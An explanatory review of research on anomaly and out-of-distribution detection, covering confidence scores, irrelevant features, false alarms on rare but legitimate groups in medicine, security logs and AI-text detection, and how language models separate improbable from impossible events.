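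The other common score is the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its best guess. The network gives each class k a number z_k, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j). Numbers of 5, 1 and 0 for three classes give a highest probability of 0.98. Numbers of −5, −9 and −10 give the same result, because only the differences between them matter. The probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1, so there is no probability left for "none of these". When Li and colleagues tested their car-and-truck example, a small network labelled many dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

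Li and colleagues then measured how much of the difficulty in detecting outside images comes from missing features and how much from surplus ones. They used four networks trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories and three collections of outside images: textures; plants and animals from iNaturalist; and ImageNet-OOD, which contains categories outside the standard 1,000. For each network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the representations of both ordinary and outside images to separate the two. No real detector has this advantage, yet the oracle still made errors on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Still, the errors suggest that some of the necessary information is absent from the representations or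 hard to extract.

Surplus features accounted for much of the remaining error. The researchers pooled representations of ordinary and outside images and kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the pool varied most, choosing whichever number gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the outside images in advance. The choice of directions also didn't transfer, since the 32 that helped a network detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images.

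### An unfamiliar input and an uncertain label

Li and colleagues object to using confidence scores to detect foreign inputs because uncertainty about an input's label is different from uncertainty about whether it came from the same source as the training data. The same objection applies to feature distances, since inputs from that source can also have unusual features. In their tests, some familiar inputs were flagged as foreign and some foreign inputs were accepted as familiar.

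Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories. The classifiers were uncertain about these pictures because more than one label was correct, and confidence-based scores could hardly separate them from ImageNet-OOD images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Conversely, networks were so confident about pictures of striped textures that their accuracy in identifying them as outside images was close to chance. Across 14 networks and the three outside collections, a threshold on softmax probability that accepted 95 per cent of ordinary images also accepted 66.5 per cent of outside images on average.

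In a test on text, Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same 95 per cent setting, it accepted about 96 per cent of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. Those pairs call for the same three judgements, so a confident answer may well be correct. The model did not detect the change of source, but many users would prefer it to accept such pairs.

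Some researchers try to fix confidence scores by measuring uncertainty about the model's weights, for example by comparing several separately trained networks. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grows and would vanish with unlimited data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When Li and colleagues estimated it for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made the detection of unfamiliar inputs worse.

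### Does broader training supply what is missing?

Pre-training on millions of varied images should lead a network to encode ears, fur, wheels and much else, making it better at recognising a dog as foreign than a network trained on only three categories. The evidence partly supports this. With the softmax score at the 95 per cent setting, a small network trained only on ImageNet accepted 83 per cent of ImageNet-OOD images, while the largest network in the comparison, pre-trained on internet-scale data, accepted 56 per cent. Li and colleagues found that, across 54 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally detected outside images better too.

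Some of the best detection results presumably came from networks that were already familiar with the supposedly foreign images. Several of the strongest networks had been pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come, and they did much better at detection with almost no gain in accuracy. Even with the oracle, the largest network's error stayed above 5 per cent, and the best real detector did much worse than the oracle. Larger networks acquired useful features slowly, and they still could not determine which ones a given user would care about.

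Most benchmarks define an anomaly as an object from a new category, and networks trained to name objects encode that difference well. The excellent scores on many benchmarks are therefore evidence that these networks can detect new categories, but weak evidence that they can detect other kinds of anomaly.

### Keeping too much

Extra detail can do harm even when it is accurate. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, in which dogs and cats are equally common overall. Each cat breed is therefore 100 times as frequent as each dog breed, and a model that records breed frequencies perfectly will rate every dog as far more unusual than every cat. A user who wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs would do better with a model that had never learned about breeds.

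Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, make this into a general argument. They compare anomaly detection to inspecting stones in a mine, where one stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest. The more attributes the inspector takes into account, the less a strange value of any one of them stands out. In their model, normal inputs have d independent attributes, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An anomaly differs only in the first attribute, whose average is shifted by Δ. The detector flags inputs whose total squared distance from the centre is too large. For large d,

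detection rate ≈ false alarm rate + Δ² e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd)

where y depends only on the chosen false alarm rate. The advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

In practice, irrelevant measurements make a detector miss many more faults. Suppose a fault shifts a motor's temperature by three standard deviations on average and changes nothing else, and the engineer accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of healthy motors. A detector that looks only at temperature catches about 85 per cent of the faults. It catches about half with nine irrelevant measurements added, 16 per cent with 99, and between 7 and 8 per cent with 999. Flagging 5 per cent of motors at random would catch 5 per cent of the faults. These figures assume that every measurement is correct and that the detector uses the exact probability density of measurements from healthy motors.

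Reiss and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical dataset with eight attributes, including glucose, insulin and age, where healthy patients were the normal cases and diabetic patients the anomalies. Their detector scored each patient by the distance to the most similar healthy patients. When they added attributes from most to least relevant, detection improved up to the fourth attribute and then got steadily worse. The result illustrates the problem but doesn't solve it, because someone has to know which attributes are relevant to put them in that order.

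They also compared two ways of using the same image representation. One scored each picture by its distance to the nearest normal pictures. The other was a linear classifier trained with labelled anomalies, which could learn to ignore irrelevant features. With features from DINO, a network pre-trained without labels, both reached an AUROC of 0.999 when the anomaly was an unfamiliar model of car. When it was an unfamiliar facial expression, the distance score reached 0.600 and the classifier 0.892. So the representation contained information about the expression, but other differences between the faces obscured it in the distance score. Because the classifier also learned from examples of the anomalies, the gap reflects the value of those examples as well as the harm from irrelevant features.

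Labels can direct a representation towards the attribute that matters or away from it. In another test, Reiss and colleagues further trained a pre-trained network to classify normal images by one attribute, then scored new images by distance. These are the AUROCs when the labels described the attribute in which the anomalies differed, and when they described a different one.

| How the anomalies differ | Labels for that attribute | Labels for another attribute |
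|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.968 | 0.671 |
| Height of the viewpoint | 0.691 | 0.556 |
| Person's identity | 0.999 | 0.728 |
| Facial expression | 0.708 | 0.553 |
| Angle of the head | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The labels made little difference for head angle, which the network already encoded prominently. In the other rows, the labels changed how well the detector worked, even though no one added anomalies to the training data.

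*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) applies the argument to foundation models, the large pre-trained networks that developers adapt to many tasks. Even if a perfect foundation model could produce any representation on request, someone would still have to request the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. This weakens the case that scale will produce a universal detector. However, the mathematics assumes that attributes are independent and count equally, and Reiss and colleagues leave more complex distributions and other kinds of detector to future work. A method that tests each attribute separately, or learns from a few labelled anomalies, can lose much less performance when extra attributes are included.

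The complaints about narrow classifiers and rich representations are compatible. A detector has to represent the relevant difference and give little weight to others, and normal examples alone don't show which difference is relevant.

### Swapping normal and abnormal

If the training examples determined what counts as normal, swapping the normal and abnormal classes would reverse a detector's judgements. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 23 detectors in *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology*. They divided images of healthy tissue into grids and drew circles in some of the cells. Each cell had a 75 per cent chance of containing a circle in the dense pattern and a 25 per cent chance in the sparse one. They trained the detectors on the dense pattern and tested whether they flagged the sparse one, then swapped the two patterns.

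| AUROC | Dense pattern is normal | Sparse pattern is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 23 detectors | 0.792 | 0.551 |
| PaDiM | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| FastFlow | 1.000 | 0.030 |

PaDiM, which fits bell curves to features from a pre-trained network, did equally well before and after the swap. FastFlow, a flow model, went from a perfect AUROC to 0.030. It still gave sparse images higher anomaly scores than dense ones almost every time, even though it had now trained only on sparse images.

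Cui and colleagues suggest that the dense pattern is easier to learn because nearly every part of the image contains a circle and a gap stands out. The arrangement of circles can't explain the asymmetry by itself, since a cell with a 75 per cent chance of a circle is as unpredictable as one with a 25 per cent chance. With 64 cells, dense images have about 48 circles and sparse ones about 16, give or take 3 or 4, so a detector that only counted circles would separate them almost perfectly in either direction. The asymmetry must therefore come from how the detectors represent circles and tissue, or from chance in a small sample.

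Chance may have affected the results, because there were only 24 training images and 32 test images. When the detectors scored small tiles of each image and the researchers combined the scores, the averages were 0.603 and 0.528, a smaller gap in the same direction. The images are also artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often swapping the classes would matter in real pathology.

### What language models keep in a summary

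Summaries also show which information a language model treats as most important, because the model keeps that information in even the shortest ones. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this in 13 models released in 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama and GPT-4o. The models summarised abstracts of clinical trials, sections of research papers in two fields, and transcripts of meetings, at lengths from 10 to 200 words. The researchers listed questions that these kinds of document usually answer, such as which condition a trial treated. They broke each document's answers into separate claims, then used another model to check which claims each summary supported.

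Even 10-word summaries of clinical trials kept the focus of the study and the condition it treated. Study design and statistical significance mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. How often the abstracts reported a type of information didn't explain its ranking. Only 26 per cent of the trial abstracts reported adverse effects and 40 per cent reported biological markers, but when an abstract included this information, summaries kept a consistent share of it.

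The models were consistent in what they kept. When a model summarised the same trial abstract several times, its choices of claims agreed at about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Models from the same developer didn't reliably agree more with each other than with other developers' models. A model's direct ratings of how important each question was were a poor guide to what it kept. The models' choices also matched the ratings of 18 human experts only weakly, so a stable sense of importance that models share may not be one that people share.

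The study compares finished models and doesn't trace their priorities to training data. Its frequencies are measured in the documents the models summarised, not in the text they learned from. Similar priorities could come from overlapping pre-training text or similar post-training. They could also come from the documents themselves, since trial abstracts follow firm conventions about what to report. Telling these explanations apart would require models that differ only in their training data.

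## Why are rare but legitimate cases flagged as anomalies?

A high anomaly score can mean that something has gone wrong, or only that the model has seen few inputs of that kind.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 normal cases, 950 from group A and 50 from group B, and its threshold flags the highest-scoring 5 per cent. If the model fits B so much worse than A that every B case scores higher than every A case, the detector flags exactly the 50 cases in B. The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent overall, as planned, but 0 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. AUROC can also be high despite this problem. If all the real anomalies score above A and below B, the AUROC is 0.95, even though the detector ranks every normal case in B as more anomalous than every real anomaly.

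Rarity can produce much of this gap even if the model fits both groups perfectly. Suppose each case is a single measurement, and groups A and B follow bell curves with the same standard deviation and centres far apart. If B supplies a twentieth of the data and A the rest, the density at B's centre is 1/19 of the density at A's, so the surprisal there is higher by ln 19, or about 2.9. A detector that flags the 5 per cent of cases with the lowest exact density will flag about 73 per cent of B and 1.4 per cent of A.

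### Rare operations on one computer

The groups can also be kinds of event within one system. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ANCHOR, which looks for intruders in a computer's audit log, a record of which programs read files, start other programs or use the network. ANCHOR trains a neural network on logs of normal operation to predict the type of each interaction from the two things involved and their history. The network's loss is the surprisal of the type that occurred.

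In normal operation the median loss was about 0.08 for reading a file and about 6.48 for one way of receiving network data. With natural logarithms, these correspond to probabilities of 92 per cent and 0.15 per cent for the correct type. Zheng and colleagues explain that the network learns frequent operations such as reads well, while infrequent ones such as executing a program may have a high loss even when nothing is wrong. They therefore give each type of interaction r its own threshold in each 15-minute window W:

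τ(W, r) = μ(W, r) + k σ(W, r)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses for that type, and k is a multiplier calibrated on harmless data. An interaction counts as suspicious if its loss exceeds the threshold for its type.

On a test log with 4 windows containing attacks and 177 without, this version found all 4 attacks and raised no false alarms. A version with one global threshold also found all 4 but flagged 124 of the harmless windows. The thresholds may not account for the whole difference, because the global version also used a cruder measure of how rare each program or file was. On five other logs, the full system flagged between 1 and 13 harmless windows.

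ANCHOR passes suspicious activity to a language model, which can make a similar mistake. An earlier system's reports, written by a language model, had described routine monitoring commands such as vmstat as an attacker's reconnaissance. ANCHOR's language model also labelled vmstat suspicious at first, but relabelled it "likely benign" after receiving a record of what was common on that machine. However, ANCHOR automatically upgrades suspicious activity to "highly suspicious" if it involves any object missing from the record, which could include a legitimate program installed last week.

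### Normal in one context, abnormal in another

A fast heartbeat is normal during exercise and may signal an emergency at rest. Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, use this example to argue that detectors should judge an observation relative to the conditions that produced it. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so its case rests on the mathematics. If c is the context, a model that ignores it learns the pooled density

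p(x) = ∫ p(x | c) p(c) dc

while the question for the doctor is whether x is improbable under p(x | c) for the patient's actual context.

Suppose a person's heart rate averages 65 beats per minute at rest (standard deviation 8) and 140 during exercise (standard deviation 12), and a fifth of the readings come from exercise. The surprisals are as follows.

| Heart rate | Pooled model | Given rest | Given exercise |
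|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 22.9 |
| 140 | 5.0 | 46.9 | 3.4 |

The pooled model passes both readings as normal in both contexts. More readings wouldn't help, because a healthy person who exercises a fifth of the time and a patient whose heart races at rest a fifth of the time could produce the same pooled curve. Comparing each reading with every context and keeping the best match wouldn't help either, since a heart rate of 140 at rest would pass as exercise. Keeping the worst match would flag nearly every healthy reading.

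Wilkinghoff and colleagues expect larger models to have the same trouble as long as training rewards them only for fitting the pooled distribution. This is convincing for a model that never receives the context. A model that learns heart rate and activity together can recognise 140 at rest as strange, but it has a different fault, which the following identity shows:

−ln p(x, c) = −ln p(x | c) − ln p(c)

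The last term penalises a reading for coming from a rare context, even if the reading is normal for that context. If an activity accounts for one reading in a thousand, the term adds 6.9 to the surprisal of each of its readings. In the two-group example, the same term accounts for B's extra 2.9. A conditional model scores only −ln p(x | c), and with the bell curves above it would flag 5 per cent of each group.

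Dropping the penalty is a mistake when the context itself is the anomaly, such as when a motor runs at the right temperature for a speed it should never reach. Wilkinghoff and colleagues accept that this can happen. They also accept that some faults break physical limits under any conditions, and that a simpler pooled model may be better for those faults.

### Healthy people who differ from the reference group

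Medical models of the normal body compare a patient with healthy people, so their results depend on which healthy people are chosen. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six detectors on about 3,000 brain scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. They then measured how much healthy tissue each detector flagged in a separate collection of 725 healthy people. All six flagged more in older people, and more in men than in women.

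Frotscher and colleagues attribute the age effect to the detectors mistaking normal ageing for disease. A shortage of older brains in the training data may also have contributed, since nearly 60 per cent of the scans came from two collections devoted to development and young adulthood. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. The more accurate detectors tended to have smaller gaps between groups.

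In *To which reference class do you belong?*, Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict the thickness of the brain's outer layer in each region from a person's age, sex and scanning site. The models express a person's difference from the prediction in standard deviations, and clinicians often read a large deviation as a sign of risk. In a public set of models trained on about 58,000 people, White people's average deviations were close to zero, while Black and Asian people's were negative across most of the brain. In one test dataset, White and Black people's deviations differed significantly in 55 per cent of regions. Nobody knows the racial make-up of the training data, because many of the contributing studies did not collect or share data on race.

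A mismatched reference group can also make a sick person look normal. If a group's healthy average is one standard deviation above the reference, a patient who has lost three standard deviations of thickness scores only −2, which is not extreme enough to be flagged at a cutoff of 2.6. Sun, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories*, applied that cutoff to 399 Chinese patients with Alzheimer's disease, using one model built mainly from Western scans and another built from Chinese scans. Judged against the Chinese model, the Western model reported too few extreme deviations on 82 of 296 brain measures and too many on 28.

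The Chinese model predicted the measurements of healthy Chinese people more accurately, which is better evidence that it is right than the number of deviations it found in patients. Finding more deviations doesn't by itself prove the model is right, since a model that flagged everything would find even more. The difference in extreme deviations was moderate for Alzheimer's disease and very small for depression.

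### Is rarity the main cause?

Some evidence links poor performance to scarcity in the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that X-ray classifiers worked best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were less common in training. This comparison can't rule out that disease is also harder to recognise in those patients.

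Evidence from face images suggests the opposite. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) ran two detectors on two collections of celebrity and public-figure portraits with labels for 111 attributes. One was an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds each image. The other was Deep SVDD, which maps normal images close to a single point. The researchers compared the flagging rates for images with and without each attribute. In more than 70 per cent of these comparisons, the higher rate was less than 1.2 times the lower.

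The exceptions depended on both the detector and the data. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the ratio for beards was about 3.2 with the autoencoder but 1.27 with Deep SVDD. On the other collection, both were below 1.1. A trait's rarity was a poor predictor of its ratio. Grey-haired people made up under 5 per cent of CelebA, yet their ratio with the autoencoder was only 1.05. High cheekbones, which about half the people in the collection had, had a ratio of 1.55.

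Across all the attributes, the ratio correlated most strongly with how much harder one group was to compress than the other, and least strongly with how unevenly the attribute split the data. The compression result is partly circular because the study measured compressibility by reconstruction error, which is also the autoencoder's anomaly score. And because the ratio always divides the higher rate by the lower, it doesn't show whether the detector flagged the rarer group more or less often. But the example of grey-haired celebrities shows that a small group can avoid excess false alarms if its members resemble everyone else in the features the model uses.

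### Writing that is too predictable

In the examples so far, rare cases get high surprisal. Detectors of AI-written text can wrongly flag text from an unusual group because the text has low surprisal. Many of these detectors use perplexity, the exponential of a text's average surprisal per token. An average surprisal of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and an average of 3 gives 20.1. These detectors flag low perplexity because language models tend to produce text to which language models assign high probability.

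*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed more than half of these essays to AI, but they made few errors on essays by American schoolchildren. The TOEFL essays had lower perplexity, which the researchers linked to a narrower range of vocabulary and phrasing. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

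A writer can belong to a minority and still produce text to which a model assigns high probability. A detector may or may not flag that writer, depending on whether its designers treat high or low probability as suspicious.

Detectors can avoid this bias. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, used perplexity and other linguistic features to build detectors from essays written for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. But they were trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose detector would do as well on coursework or job applications.

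### Separate thresholds, balanced data and conditional models

Raising a shared threshold reduces false alarms for every group but can widen the relative gap between groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives an example from census records, though it uses a simple screening rule that counts matching attributes, not a learned detector. With a threshold of three matches, the rule falsely flagged 70 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander men and 17 per cent of Black women. With a threshold of seven, the rates fell to 7.7 per cent and about 0.1 per cent, but the ratio between them rose from 4 to 107.

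Giving each group its own threshold can equalise false-alarm rates. In the opening example, a 5 per cent threshold within each group would flag about 47 members of A and two or three of B. But B's threshold would then depend on only those two or three cases, so it is unreliable. It is also higher than the common threshold, so it misses real anomalies in B that score between the two.

Flagging each group at the same rate does more damage when real anomalies are common in the small group. Livanos and Davidson note that without labelled anomalies, developers can equalise how often a detector flags each group but not how often it is wrong. Suppose 19 of the 950 members of A and 10 of the 50 members of B are real anomalies, and the detector ranks them all correctly. If it flags 29 cases in total, at the same rate in each group, it will flag about 28 in A, including 9 false alarms, and 1 in B,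 missing the other 9 anomalies there. Setting each group's threshold from verified normal cases avoids this problem if there are enough of them.

ANCHOR's formula has a similar weakness if the mean and standard deviation come from the window being examined, because anomalies in that window raise the threshold. If all the normal events of a type have one loss and all the malicious events have a higher one, the malicious events exceed the threshold only if they make up less than 1/(1 + k²) of that type. For k = 3, the limit is one in ten, so two malicious events among 1,000 would be flagged but two among 20 would not.

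Balancing the training data removes the penalty for rarity, but a group that varies more can still be flagged more often. If A and B each supply half the data and B's standard deviation is twice A's, an exact density model that flags 5 per cent of the balanced data flags about 7 per cent of B and 3 per cent of A. Frotscher and colleagues found that most of their brain-scan detectors performed almost as well with 92 training scans as with nearly 3,000, which suggests that collecting more scans wouldn't help much. They did not vary the balance of the data, so the effect of adding mainly older people remains untested. They also proposed adjusting thresholds for scanner, age or sex, but did not test this.

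Rutherford and colleagues tested conditional models by training new ones with and without self-reported race as an input. In one collection, White and Black people's deviations differed significantly in 51 per cent of brain regions without race as an input and in 5 per cent with it. In the other, the UK Biobank, the share fell from 37 to 7 per cent. Including race helped less for the Asian group in the UK Biobank. The share of regions where their deviations differed significantly from White people's fell from 25 to 19 per cent, and their average deviations mostly changed sign instead of moving to zero.

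The researchers suspect that they had too few Asian participants or that their way of encoding race was too rigid. Only about 60 of the nearly 30,000 people in the UK Biobank training set, or 0.2 per cent, were Asian. The smaller collection had only about 14 Asian people in training, and an average from 14 people typically differs from the true average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even with race included, a classifier could still use people's deviations to predict their race well above chance, so matching the averages hadn't made the groups statistically alike.

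*Bioethical and critical consciousness in clinical translational neuroscience* criticizes separate racial norms in cognitive testing as faulty and describes calls to remove race from models of the normal brain. By contrast, *A world view*, a review of research on cognitive decline, cites studies in which norms that took account of native language, race or ethnicity may have improved diagnosis by allowing for the effects of social disadvantage. But if poor medical care has made a condition common in a group, the condition will count as normal under a norm fitted to that group, and the people who most need attention will not be flagged.

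## How do language models tell the ordinary from the improbable and the impossible?

Unlike the anomalies discussed so far, such as overheating motors and attacks on computers, some events described in text never happen, and people don't treat all of these alike. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) studies the differences by finishing the same phrase in several ways. Chilling a drink using ice is probable. Using snow is improbable, though no law of nature prevents it. Using fire is impossible in our world but could happen in a story about magic. Using yesterday is inconceivable, because the words, taken literally, don't describe an event in any world.

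Counting how often each thing has chilled a drink could distinguish ice from snow, but not fire from yesterday, because neither has ever chilled one. A language model learns from sentences rather than events, so it may still treat fire and yesterday differently.

### How people sort the events

Hu and colleagues wrote 70 sets of phrases like this one. They asked 149 people to label events as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense, a plainer word for inconceivable. In a separate experiment, 50 people rated how likely the events were on a slider from 0 to 100.

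| Intended category | Answers that matched it | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

Random answers would match 25 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. People labelled improbable events as probable 36 per cent of the time and impossible events as nonsense 24 per cent of the time.

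The likelihood ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, even though people usually labelled them differently. So people can't have been sorting these events only by how likely they seemed on that scale. Hu and colleagues don't rule out that people have a finer sense of likelihood that would show up if they had to rank the events.

### What else affects a sentence's probability

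The obvious way to test whether a language model distinguishes ordinary, improbable and impossible events is to compare the probabilities it gives to sentences describing them. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability, is therefore the sum of the tokens' surprisals. But many things besides the event described affect a sentence's surprisal.

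A sentence's probability depends partly on its length, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If the average surprisal is 3 nats per token, a ten-token sentence has a surprisal of 30 and a twelve-token sentence has 36. The shorter sentence is then about 400 times as probable, even if it describes a stranger event. Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the surprisal over the tokens of the ending.

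The probability a model gives a sentence also depends on its phrasing. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats the probability of a string of words as a combination of how likely the message is and how likely a writer is to express it that way. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, but a model can give them different probabilities. If writers have ten equally common ways to describe an event, each gets only a tenth of the event's probability, which adds 2.3 to the surprisal.

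Rare words also raise surprisal, whatever event they describe. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) measured this effect for about 15,000 metaphorical words in context, using Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the rank correlation between a word's surprisal and its rarity in the training text peaked at 0.95 early in training, when the model's surprisals reflected little beyond word counts. The correlation later settled at about 0.60, and it was weaker in larger models, which make more use of context.

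A researcher can't tell from a high surprisal alone what is wrong with a sentence. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) found that ungrammatical prompts had about the same surprisal as grammatical prompts that were odd in context. Prompts with an odd meaning had a higher surprisal than either.

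Language models' bias towards probable text also affects tasks with a single correct answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this effect because language models learn by predicting the next word. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent if it wasn't.

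Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. A well-known cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and it appears in internet text over 100 times as often as the 12-place version. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning, but it turned the same sentence into a fluent remark about the apocalypse when the shift was 12. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the text or task was probable.

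### When the impossible sentence is more probable

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tried to separate whether an event is possible from how typical it is and how closely its words are related in meaning, because the three usually go together. They changed the last word of sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor." A patient or a guest could conceivably discover a cure, but a medication or a stamp could not, because discovering something requires a mind. Of the four replacements, only "patient" and "medication" are related to cures and diseases.

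They tested dozens of models that had been pre-trained but not post-trained, and counted a model as correct on a pair if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of any model on about 154 English pairs of each kind.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
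| doctor | stamp | 96% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 86% | 98% |
| patient | stamp | 87% | 99% |
| patient | medication | 69% | 79% |
| guest | stamp | 68% | 85% |
| guest | medication | 17% | 43% |

Every model did worse than chance when the impossible word fitted the topic and the possible one didn't. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake than from an explorer. They also performed at or below chance on a similar test in Mandarin. A researcher who tested only the examples about doctors and stamps would instead conclude that the models had almost perfect knowledge of what is possible.

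Most writing stays on its topic, so relatedness is usually a good guide to the next word. Training to predict the next word therefore rewards a model for relying on relatedness, and more of the same training won't necessarily correct the mistakes this causes. Michaelov and colleagues tested this on Pythia models of ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally improved with training, but on the guest and medication pairs it never rose above chance, and the larger models tended to get worse.

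The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. Models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common.

### Where probability does separate the categories

Hu and colleagues got a more favourable result for sentence probability. They measured the surprisal of each ending given the phrase before it, using three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3. In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was highest for ungrammatical ones, such as "chilling a drink using onto". The surprisals also predicted people's likelihood ratings. However, they varied widely among impossible and inconceivable events, even though people rated nearly all of these close to zero.

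Both studies tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its surprisals separated all four of Hu and colleagues' categories on average, but it chose correctly on only 31 per cent of Michaelov and colleagues' hardest pairs. This is probably because Hu and colleagues didn't select impossible endings on the basis of how closely they related to the rest of the phrase. Sentence probability can then give the right order, because descriptions of possible events tend to use related words, but it fails when researchers deliberately choose words that don't follow this pattern.

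### Measuring a direction inside the model

A model might represent whether an event is possible even if its output probabilities also depend on other things. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (*Is This Just Fantasy?*, 2025) looked for such a representation using difference vectors, a technique from work on steering what models write. They turned the phrases from *Shades of Zero* into full sentences and used them because each set has matching sentences in all four categories.

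To find the direction that separates probable from impossible sentences, they gave a model both versions of each sentence separately. They recorded the model's internal numbers at the final full stop, where it has processed the whole sentence. They did this at a chosen layer, one of the successive stages of computation in the network. If r⁺ is the representation of the probable sentence in a pair and r⁻ that of the impossible one, the difference vector is the average over all n pairs:

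v = (1/n) Σ (r⁺ − r⁻)

To classify a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's representation by v, number by number, and added up the products. They labeled the sentence with the higher total as the probable one.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers. In one pair, the probable sentence is (3, 1) and the impossible one is (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). In another pair, they are (4, 3) and (1, 2), a difference of (3, 1). The average difference is (2.5, 0). A new pair at (2, 5) and (1, 9) gets scores of 5 and 2.5, so the sentence at (2, 5) is classified as probable. The second number doesn't affect the scores because its differences in the original pairs, −1 and 1, cancel out. Averaging the differences between real sentences should also cancel those that come from particular words, such as "ice" and "fire", and keep whatever distinguishes the categories in general.

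Lepori and colleagues made a vector for each pair of the four categories, six in all. They chose each vector's layer by repeatedly making the vector from four-fifths of the sentences and testing it on the rest.

### Testing the vectors on other sentences

Lepori and colleagues also applied the vectors to three other collections of sentences. The first includes biologically impossible events, such as someone being born with two wings, while the impossible events in the original sentences were physically impossible. Michaelov and colleagues took their English sentences from the second. In the third, some inconceivable sentences reorder the words of a probable one, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". Lepori and colleagues classify a laptop buying something as inconceivable, whereas Michaelov and colleagues would call it impossible.

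The researchers tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In the five with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors were on average at least as accurate as sentence probability for every pairing the collections allowed them to test, sometimes by a large margin. Sentence probability worked for the reordered sentences but was systematically misleading for those with related words, while the vectors worked for both.

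The comparison favours the vectors in one respect, because the researchers made them from labelled examples, while sentence probability used none. Similarly, in Reiss and colleagues' experiment with facial expressions, a classifier trained on labelled anomalies found information that a distance score had missed. But Lepori and colleagues checked that the vectors' better results didn't come from a lucky choice of layer. They chose layers in the same way for random directions and for the directions in which the representations of ordinary text vary most, and neither did as well overall as the vectors.

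In the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors were less accurate than in the larger models, and they were worse than sentence probability at telling probable sentences from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues infer that these models have no single direction that covers both a laptop buying a teacher and a cake baking inside a sigh. Limited training data may be part of the reason, along with model size. Four of the six are versions of GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, far less than newer models use.

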